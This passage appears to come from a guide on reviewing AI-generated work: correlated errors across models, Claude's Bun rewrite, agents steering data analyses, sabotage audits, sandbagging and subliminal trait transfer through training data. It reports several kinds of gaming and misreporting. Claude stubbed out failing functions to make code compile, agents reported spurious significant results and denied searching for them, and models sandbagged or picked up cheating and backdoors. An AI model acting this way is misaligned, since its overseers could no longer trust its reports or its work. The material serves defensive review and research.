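Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that shows how much smaller the benefit becomes. If two versions have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of inputs on which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two versions of the export script each get 500 of 10,000 test databases (5%) wrong. In the worst case, they produce the same wrong file whenever both are wrong, so comparing their files doesn't reveal those errors.

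| Correlation between errors | Databases on which both are wrong | Share of the first version's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 73 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 168 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 358 | 29% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 500 | 0% |

When both versions have the same error rate p, the last column equals (1 − p)(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.3 therefore removes 30% of the benefit an independent version would have provided.

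The second version's accuracy also matters. If its error rate were 1% instead of 5%, with the correlation still at 0.3, both versions would be wrong on about 70 databases instead of 168. Keeping the error rate at 5% and cutting the correlation to about 0.1 would have nearly the same effect. So it can be a mistake to choose a weak model as the second author merely because it is different.

### Similar mistakes in different models

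Models' errors are often substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

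Later results vary with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 when pairs of models judged whether simple claims were true. They also tested classifiers that use the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

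A majority vote can hide these errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who investigated every disagreement could have caught most of the vote's errors. The reviewer of the export script therefore has good reason to examine each difference instead of accepting the majority result.

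#### Results for code

Programs from different models also share failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. Five versions from a single model achieved only 24% of the improvement expected. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution, so a second attempt by the same model is a poor substitute for an attempt by a different one. Shared failures were more common on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Most of the models are old or small by late-2026 standards.

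Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with more capable models. Agents wrote 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. One unusually poor program accounts for most of the 115, so the gap would be much wider without it.

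Many of the failures came from the same misunderstanding. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Several agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line. The mistake appeared in all three languages.

Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But the worst groups failed on 419, because two programs with the same error can outvote a correct one. A reviewer who looks into disagreements would catch such an error as long as one of the three versions was right.

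A human author may provide more independence than another model. Almeida and colleagues paired programs for three short contest problems and counted the inputs on which both programs in a pair failed. These are roughly the failures a reviewer could miss by comparing outputs, because the outputs differ when only one program fails. On one problem, with programs that failed on average once in 100,000 inputs, two human-written programs failed together 212 times less often than one program failed alone. The figure was 119 for two model-written programs and 407 for one of each. Mixed pairs did best in most comparisons. However, the human programs predate language models, and a colleague who uses an AI assistant today may be less independent.

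A reviewer can detect some shared errors even when every version agrees. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models accept both claims, the reviewer can tell that they share an error without knowing the right answer. The reviewer can similarly shuffle the customers in a test database. If two versions of the script then both export different records than before, both are wrong. But this method misses consistent mistakes, which often made up a large part of the total in Gorbett and colleagues' tests.

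#### Whether hidden purposes are shared

Two models can make the same mistakes without sharing a hidden purpose. Models trained on much of the same public text can share a misunderstanding of geometry, but an insider who tampered with one company's model wouldn't affect another company's by doing so. Another company's model may therefore be better at exposing that insider's backdoor than at exposing an ordinary mistake, provided that some test triggers the backdoor.

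Making a second version independently loses its advantage if the source of the hidden purpose reached both models. Poisoned public pages could enter several companies' training data, and two agents that read the same bug report could follow the same hidden instruction. When choosing a second author, the reviewer should consider which possible sources the two authors share. Using a different company's model removes one shared source, and having a person write from the original request without AI help removes several.

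### The Bun port

An older program can serve as the second version, which makes it possible to check very large AI rewrites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the language Zig into Rust in May 2026. The translation covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. It would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and wrote the account, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

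Bun's existing tests were a strong check of function because they were in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old and new programs. On one Linux system, the test suite contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. All the tests passed on six platforms before Sumner accepted the code, and he confirmed that none had been skipped or deleted.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the changes without the author's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught several serious memory errors in code that had compiled. Sumner also watched the process for problems. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing the failing functions with empty ones, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to make them reject such workarounds.

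The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before and then broke. In one case, the old program performed a necessary step inside a check on its own work. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version users receive, so the step then ran only in the developers' version. In another, a temporary value reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the limit. The developers have fixed all 19. They have also tested the parts that read code and data files on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 further corrections.

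Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17 and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) independently checked whether Claude Code uses the Rust version by searching a copy of it, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Together with the tests, this use is good evidence that the new Bun does nearly everything the old one did.

They are much weaker evidence about purpose. The tests check the behaviour that Bun's developers thought to specify, and code that opened an extra connection only under rare conditions could pass all of them. Claude wrote the code, reviewed it and later carried out 11 rounds of security review, so tampering with the model could have affected all of those steps. Sumner read much of the code beside the original, but the change added more than a million lines. Nothing in his account suggests that Bun has a hidden purpose.

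A close translation is also not an independent version, because it copies the old program's faults. Sumner found an off-by-one error in the original Zig code that the Rust version repeated. If the Zig code had contained a backdoor, a faithful translation would have kept it.

But the close translation makes additions easier to find. Another company's model could match each Rust function with its Zig original and list any code without a match. A person could then read that list instead of the whole program. A reviewer could also run both versions on the same JavaScript projects, record every file, connection and new process, and investigate any that appeared in only one version.

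## Checking a data analysis or a research result

Reviewers of the Bun port could compare the new program's output with the old one's. Reviewers of a data analysis can rarely make such a comparison, because people commission analyses when they don't know the answer. An analysis also depends on many choices that competent people disagree about. Its code can run correctly and every sentence in its report can be true, even if somebody made those choices to reach a particular conclusion.

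Human analysts often disagree without any such intention. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 457 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published studies, with at least five people working on one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only about a third of the effect sizes closely matched the original. So if a reviewer's analysis gives a different number from the agent's, the difference is weak evidence about the agent's motives.

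*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's intelligence, which includes choosing suitable methods, from their integrity, which pressure or a preferred answer can undermine. A review that checks only whether the methods are suitable mostly tests intelligence.

### Where steering can enter

Suppose the company with the export script sends a reminder email to customers in some regions, then asks an agent whether the email increased renewals. The agent can begin steering the result by changing the question to whether the email increased renewals among customers who opened it. Those customers were probably more likely to renew anyway.

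AI systems that choose their own tests can change the question being tested in a similar way. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked The AI Scientist v2, which carries out whole research projects, to pick four of 20 test datasets. The share of its choices that came from the easiest of five difficulty levels was 18% when it saw only the datasets' names and 47% when it also saw the best previous scores.

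Excluding data is another way to change the answer. In one run, a system called Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the data it had received, and in another it used data it had generated itself. Neither resulting paper mentioned this. The reason recorded in the log for using generated data was faster training or prototyping, so this looks more like haste than deceit, but readers of the paper couldn't have known that the data was generated.

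The statistical model, the formula that relates the email to renewals, involves more choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data but opposing opinions about immigration. Two agents found nearly the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration opinion treated the link as a finding. The other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Many statisticians would defend either choice.

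An agent can also run many analyses and report only one. Luo and colleagues altered the scores of five candidate experiments so that the one with the worst development score had the best final test score. The AI Scientist v2 then selected that candidate in 49% of 200 trials. It never selected the worst candidate when the development and test scores agreed.

Checking the code won't reveal misleading wording or omissions in the report. "Renewals rose after the email" is true even if they rose just as much in regions that received no email. The report might also leave out that the company cut its prices in the same week.

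### Thirty-two answers to one question

The renewal analysis involves at least five choices, each with two defensible options, so there are at least 2⁵ = 32 possible analyses. In this invented example, one option for each choice gives a higher estimate than the other, by an amount that doesn't depend on the other choices.

| Choice | Option with the lower estimate | Option with the higher estimate | Difference in percentage points |
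|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who joined in the last three months | Include them | Exclude them | 0.4 |
| Time allowed for renewing | 90 days | 30 days | 0.6 |
| Adjustment for account size | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Customers whose email bounced | Count them as emailed | Leave them out | 1.0 |
| Comparison | Other regions this year | The same regions last year | 1.8 |

With every lower option, the email appears to reduce renewals by 2.0 points. With every higher option, it appears to raise them by 2.6.

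The agent reports that "the reminder raised renewals by 2.6 percentage points (p = 0.01)". The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the reminder had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If every estimate here has a standard error of one percentage point, an estimate must be at least about two points from zero to be significant.

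The agent's result looks less impressive next to the other 31:

| Estimated change in renewals | Number of analyses |
|---|---|
| −2.0 to −1.0 | 6 |
| −0.8 to −0.2 | 7 |
| 0.0 to 0.8 | 9 |
| 1.0 to 1.8 | 7 |
| 2.0 to 2.6 | 3 |

The median estimate across all 32 analyses is 0.3 points. Three analyses show a significant increase, one shows a significant decrease, and the agent reported the highest estimate.

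The p-value of 0.01 is misleading because it is valid only if the agent would have run this analysis whatever the data looked like. If the email did nothing and the 32 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. These analyses share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

It would also be wrong to say that the email has a three in 32 chance of working. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, objects to such counts because analyses are not random draws from anything. Somebody chose which analyses to list, and adding ten more variants of one choice would change the count without adding evidence. When she asked Claude Code to vary the analysis in one of her own papers, it summarised the results with this kind of count.

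The 32 results are more useful for finding out which choices matter. The choice of comparison group changes the estimate most, so the reviewer should make that choice before deciding how to handle new customers. Some options may also be wrong. If the emailed regions have larger accounts, and larger accounts renew more often anyway, the analysis has to adjust for account size. That rules out 16 of the 32 analyses, including all three that found significant increases.

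### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Researchers can now run this kind of comparison with hundreds of AI analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested four models on three datasets, giving them a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate for each. The prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. Between those two extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible made only a modest difference.

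An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 67%. It rejected more than half of the runs whose prompt encouraged a search for support, and between 21% and 23% of the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but didn't close it.

Miao and colleagues tested whether an opinion alone could steer an analysis. They wrote two opposing opinions on each of four questions, such as whether coffee affects health, and gave each opinion to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two sides' estimates were nearly identical at first, drifted apart as the agents explored, and moved further apart when the agents chose what to report. On the question about immigration, the two sides still disagreed after the researchers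 shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the agents' 160 analyses, and a majority of three human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they examined. The AI and human reviewers saw only a summary of the final method, much as a reader of a published paper would, so they could not see what else the agent had tried.

Newer models seem to resist this kind of steering. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) closely reproduced the immigration result with Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned opinion. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also found that giving Claude Code and Codex an anti-immigration opinion changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

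### Asking for a significant result

The same newer models respond strongly when someone asks for an impressive finding. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials with 2,000 participants for an employment programme that had no effect. They told agents that a team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" and asked the agents to explain their choice. A test fixed in advance would give a significant result in about 5% of these datasets.

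| Model | Significant result reported when no effect existed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

On real data from three published studies, with a treatment that could have had no effect, Luna reported significant results 97% of the time.

The programs Luna wrote were statistically sound. On fresh simulated data with no effect, they gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time. The error came from choosing a program after seeing the results, so a reviewer who tests only the finished program will find nothing wrong.

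A reviewer can detect this by making the agent choose again. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and give it many random subsamples of the data. They then calculate

λ = how often the agent picks the same analysis when its result looks favourable ÷ how often it picks that analysis overall

The corrected p-value is the original multiplied by λ, which is 1 if the results don't influence the choice. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, Luna's λ was 1.72, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials, λ was typically about 19, and the corrected test gave false positives 5.1% of the time.

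The correction takes hundreds of reruns, and it misses some real effects. When the researchers added a real increase of 6.2 percentage points in employment, the corrected test detected it in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance.

An agent's assurance that it didn't search for a result is poor evidence. In an analysis of immigration data, Luna described its extra regressions as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result looked favourable. On the minimum-wage data, Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the most significant of about 30 results, and it was almost exactly as likely to choose an analysis whether or not the result looked favourable. But it reported significant results in 74% of the trials with no effect, so good behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

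In these experiments, the pressure came from the user's request, so the reviewer of the renewal analysis should read the prompt before looking for a more sinister explanation.

### A checking procedure

The best time to start is before the agent sees the data. The company writes down the question, the exclusions, the statistical model and the result that would count as a yes. This reduces the 32 analyses to one. The agent can still suggest others, as long as the report labels them as later ideas. When the research depends on a language model, people can also try several models and keep the one whose result they like. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes publishing the plan and using the first eligible model released after that.

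After the analysis, the reviewer reruns the saved code on the original records rather than a cleaned file, because the agent may have excluded customers while cleaning it. Asking the agent to repeat the analysis doesn't replace this step, since *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differ between runs with identical settings. A written description of the method is a poor substitute for the code. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published estimates, agents with the original code matched them exactly. Agents with only a description of the methods matched about 1% or fewer exactly, partly because the description left out decisions such as how to treat people who hadn't stated their income.

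The reviewer also needs a log of every run, including the ones the agent abandoned. The computer that runs the analysis should create this log, so that it doesn't depend on the agent to report its runs fully and honestly. Luo and colleagues measured how much logs help an AI auditor. For each of four kinds of flaw, they used 200 projects, half of which were flawed.

| Evidence the auditor had | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
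|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. For selective reporting, adding the logs and code raised detection from 32% to 67%, while false positives hardly changed. The auditor was told which kind of flaw to look for each time, so its job was easier than a reviewer's.

The reviewer can then vary the choices, as in the 32 analyses, but no list will include every choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses were not on the fixed list they had drawn up, and that in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

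Miao and colleagues suggest having many agents propose analyses, at about $1.68 and 15 minutes each, and calculating how often an analysis gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. This frequency, which they call the m-value, can still miss selective choice of an analysis. Luna's immigration result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, although λ showed that the result had influenced the choice.

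Data with a known answer provide a more direct test. The reviewer shuffles the record of who received the email, which breaks any real connection with renewals, and has the agent repeat the whole job on 20 shuffled copies. An agent that doesn't search for significance should report about one significant result across the 20 copies. Four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. At Miao and colleagues' prices, the 20 runs would cost about $34. The reviewer can also add an artificial three-point increase to some copies and check whether the agent finds it. Any description accompanying the data has to match the altered version, because Gunsilius and colleagues' agents noticed discrepancies and spent time trying to resolve them.

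Finally, someone other than the agent should draw the conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code 20 times on the immigration question with a neutral prompt, and it judged the hypothesis supported in 10% of runs. When they instructed it to look for supporting results, the share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The company can give the estimates, without the agent's text, to a colleague who doesn't know which answer anyone hopes for and have that colleague apply the rule the company wrote down at the start.

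### How often auditors find planted flaws

Research code can also contain deliberate flaws that change a result. *research sabotage in ml codebases* describes a benchmark made from nine machine-learning projects, each with an unaltered version and one or two altered versions that reach a different main finding. Auditors received a paper and its code, with an even chance of getting an altered version. They estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed up to five corrections. Human auditors had just under two hours with the code and had help from AI.

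| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rating an altered project as more suspicious than an honest one | 77% | 68% |
| First proposed correction was right | 42% | 38% |
| One of five proposed corrections was right | 53% | 54% |

Guessing would score 50% on the top row. The people and two of the three models gave most projects a probability of sabotage above 50%, because honest projects also contain bugs and strange decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave a probability below 50%, even when it had proposed the right correction. A reviewer should therefore read an auditor's list of possible faults as well as the overall verdict.

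Auditors were noticeably better at correcting errors in code or mathematics than at correcting unsuitable experimental choices, such as using the wrong data. A person's time is therefore better spent checking whether the experiment could have answered the question than looking for bugs. The exact rates are uncertain because the results cover only nine projects and the models are no longer current.

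Reviewers who see only a paper find fewer flaws. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several AI reviewers mentioned the planted error in 27% of 115 papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a more informative design: it planted 357 errors in 30 papers and measured false positives on clean copies. Tools helped when they gave the model something it lacked. In the astrophysics papers, for example, a system that had to retrieve the cited papers was by far the best at detecting false citations.

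As with code changes, most alarms are false when deliberate flaws are rare. If 1 in 100 analyses had a deliberate flaw, an auditor with the 78% detection rate and 30% false-alarm rate that Luo and colleagues measured would be right in about 1 of every 39 alarms.

### Deliberately weak work

A model could also damage research by deliberately doing it badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is one of the pathways in Anthropic's risk report. Sandbagging seems harder to prove than active tampering because the work contains only mediocre decisions. But *research sabotage in ml codebases* notes that its impact is limited, since poor work can hide a real effect but can't make a false one appear.

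One poor result is little evidence of sabotage, because honest experiments often fail. Other evidence doesn't suggest that sabotage is common. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, and overeagerness explained many of those cases.

A pattern across many tasks is better evidence that a model is holding back than a single failure is. Suppose an honest model fails 20% of tasks on some topic, a model that holds back (sandbags) on that topic fails 40%, and the reviewer starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that this model sandbags. Each failure doubles the odds of sandbagging, and each success multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

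| Failures on the topic | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the model holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 16 of 40 | about 66 | 6% |
| 40 of 100 | about 35,000 | 97% |

The 97% is based on only two explanations, but there are others. The topic may be harder, or the model may have seen fewer good examples of it in training. To test whether the topic is harder, the reviewer can give another company's model the same tasks, along with equally long tasks on other topics. If both models do worse on the suspect topic, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

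Matched pairs of tasks are even better. The reviewer gives the model the same data and code twice and changes only the stated purpose, for example from a safety study to a sales forecast. Graders then score the results without knowing which purpose was stated. If the work is consistently worse for one purpose, the difficulty of the calculation can't explain it. The model may be reacting to the wording rather than pursuing an aim, but the company still knows not to rely on it for that kind of work.

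## Checking material that other models will read or learn from

People can question an analysis and rerun it, but some artefacts mainly affect other AI systems. These include datasets used to train models, tests used to decide whether a model is fit for use, and documents or code comments that agents read while they work.

Suppose the company with the export script wants a small model to answer customers' emails. It asks a large model to write 10,000 example replies and trains the small model on them. A reviewer can read any reply and judge whether it is polite and correct, but training on the replies can have effects that nobody could predict by reading them.

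### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with that trait. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, has five steps:

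1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, without mentioning owls.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, which means training an existing model further on a small collection of examples. The student is a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction.
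5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student. The control student learned from numbers written by a model with no such instruction.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. In one comparison, which used a politician instead of an animal, the student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

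The effect isn't universal. The same model, Qwen, became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teachers that favoured them. Another model, Ministral, hardly changed in any of the tests.

Inspecting the numbers doesn't reveal the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from the control lists. Given one of each, it would identify the teacher's list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

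Filters for ordinary text have a similar weakness. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from faithful paraphrases of other text, written by a teacher that preferred dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the teacher's preference. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that blocking words on a published list of offensive terms didn't stop five of those words from becoming at least a thousand times more probable in the student.

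Traits more serious than a favourite animal can also pass to a student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with a harmless backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on this teacher's numbers answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next fragment of text, which contain more information than the text alone, so a student that sees only text might learn less.

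### Why a shared starting model matters

A theoretical result in the 2025 paper partly explains the effect. Under certain conditions, learning from a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both began with the same weights (Tang, Anand and Paulo, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. On any given input, its outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

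student's change = ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the two changes point the same way, we multiply them together:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A list of numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher just as a question about owls can. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its outputs depend on its weights differently.

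This covers only one small step, not how far the student moves or whether it will show the trait. Experiments in which the teacher and student start from different models have also had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama student never named cats in 1,000 answers before training, but named them in a few percent of its answers afterward. The Qwen student named them in 57% to 80% of its answers after training.

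Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, mostly with small Pythia models. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than every control student's, and measured how much the preference rose in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
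| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can transfer without a shared starting model, but sharing one makes transfer through numbers much stronger. It matters less in other settings. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, pairs that started from the same model had no consistent advantage. *Phantom Transfer*, the study in which a screening model failed to remove poisoned samples, also found that traits can pass between model families through ordinary language.

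Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a Pythia model.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only under the standing instructions used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and in 12.9% without any, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who leaves out the training instructions could therefore miss most of the effect.

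### Data that is harmless alone

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Harmless data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, so the extra training time didn't cause the German answers.

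The 5,000 lists always pair the task of continuing numbers with the name Michael, so they don't show whether the trait belongs to the task or the name. Training tends to link the trait to the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the trait, so the name explains the trait better.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of this. If the ordinary lists closely resemble the poisoned ones, then

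share of the trait that the student shows = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

where p is the number of poisoned lists and n the number of ordinary ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give about 3%, and adding the 100,000 ordinary lists gives about 76%. They chose those values to show the shape of the effect, so the similarity to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model. But it does illustrate the inspector's difficulty, because someone who examines only the poisoned lists doesn't know n.

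The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of gaming a grading rule, with a prompt that asked for it. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. When they replaced most of the examples with clean ones, the share rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary prompt, the share stayed close to the original model's, so a test without the special prompt would have missed the change.

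These experiments used small models and data that the researchers constructed. Clean data doesn't always make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the transfer. The effect in their own experiments occurs only when the poisoned items share a feature that the clean items lack. When they removed the names from all the lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

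Reading the email replies one at a time is still worthwhile, because it can catch wrong answers, leaked addresses and openly harmful advice. But it isn't enough to show that the dataset is safe, because a reply can carry a trait that no reader can see, and its effect can depend on replies in another file. The number of bad items doesn't reliably predict how harmful the dataset will be either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5% of a harmful dataset gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% gave 20%.

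Random samples tend to miss poisoned documents when there are only a few, just as they miss rare harmful changes to code. Banerjee and Aarne note that this problem gets worse as datasets grow.

### Checking a dataset as a whole

The easiest additional check is to record each email reply's provenance. The company saves the name and version of the model that wrote the reply, the instructions and request it received, and the filters the reply passed. Saving these details takes little effort when the model writes the reply, but they may be impossible to reconstruct later, since even a trained classifier could barely distinguish one teacher model's numbers from another's. If the model's maker later announces a fault in one version, the company can remove that version's replies and retrain.

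The record should stay in a separate file that the student never receives. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything in the training text that identifies its source, such as a tag naming the model, because the tag could become a trigger. They haven't tested this as a defence, although the result with the deleted names suggests it could work.

Once the company knows which model wrote the replies, it can test that model directly for unwanted traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests doing this because filters are unreliable. But the test covers only the traits someone thinks to check for. Tang and colleagues also found that teacher models with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how they had learned them.

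#### A teacher from another model family

The company could choose a teacher from a different model family than its small model. It might have to pay another supplier or accept worse replies, and it would need to check that the supplier's terms allow this use. It would also need to find out which starting model each came from, because models with different product names can share one.

This would probably help less than the experiments with numbers suggest, because the email replies are in ordinary language, which may carry traits between model families. Both models may also have learned from the same poisoned public pages.

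#### Trial training with a control dataset

To find out what a dataset does to a model, the company can train one on it. For the email model, a trial could work like this:

1. Take a copy of the model that the company plans to use and train it on the whole planned mixture, including any data from other sources.
2. Have a different model answer the same customer emails, and pass its replies through the same filters. This is the control dataset.
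3. Train a second copy on the same mixture, with the control replies in place of the original ones.
4. Give both copies the same test questions and look for differences.

The control matters because any fine-tuning changes a model. A difference between the copies suggests that the source of the replies caused it, though the reason may just be that one model writes better replies. The company should repeat the trial with newly generated replies, because Nief and colleagues found that random variation in the generated data affected their results much more than random variation in training.

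Training three times on each of the two datasets takes six runs. If each run takes half an hour on a processor that rents for $4 an hour, the runs cost $12 in total. Generating the replies and examining the results will usually cost more.

If the two copies each answer 1,000 questions, and one gives a certain kind of bad answer 5% of the time and the other 2%, the difference is more than three standard errors, which chance variation between answers would rarely produce. But results can vary more between training runs, so the difference should also appear in the repeated runs.

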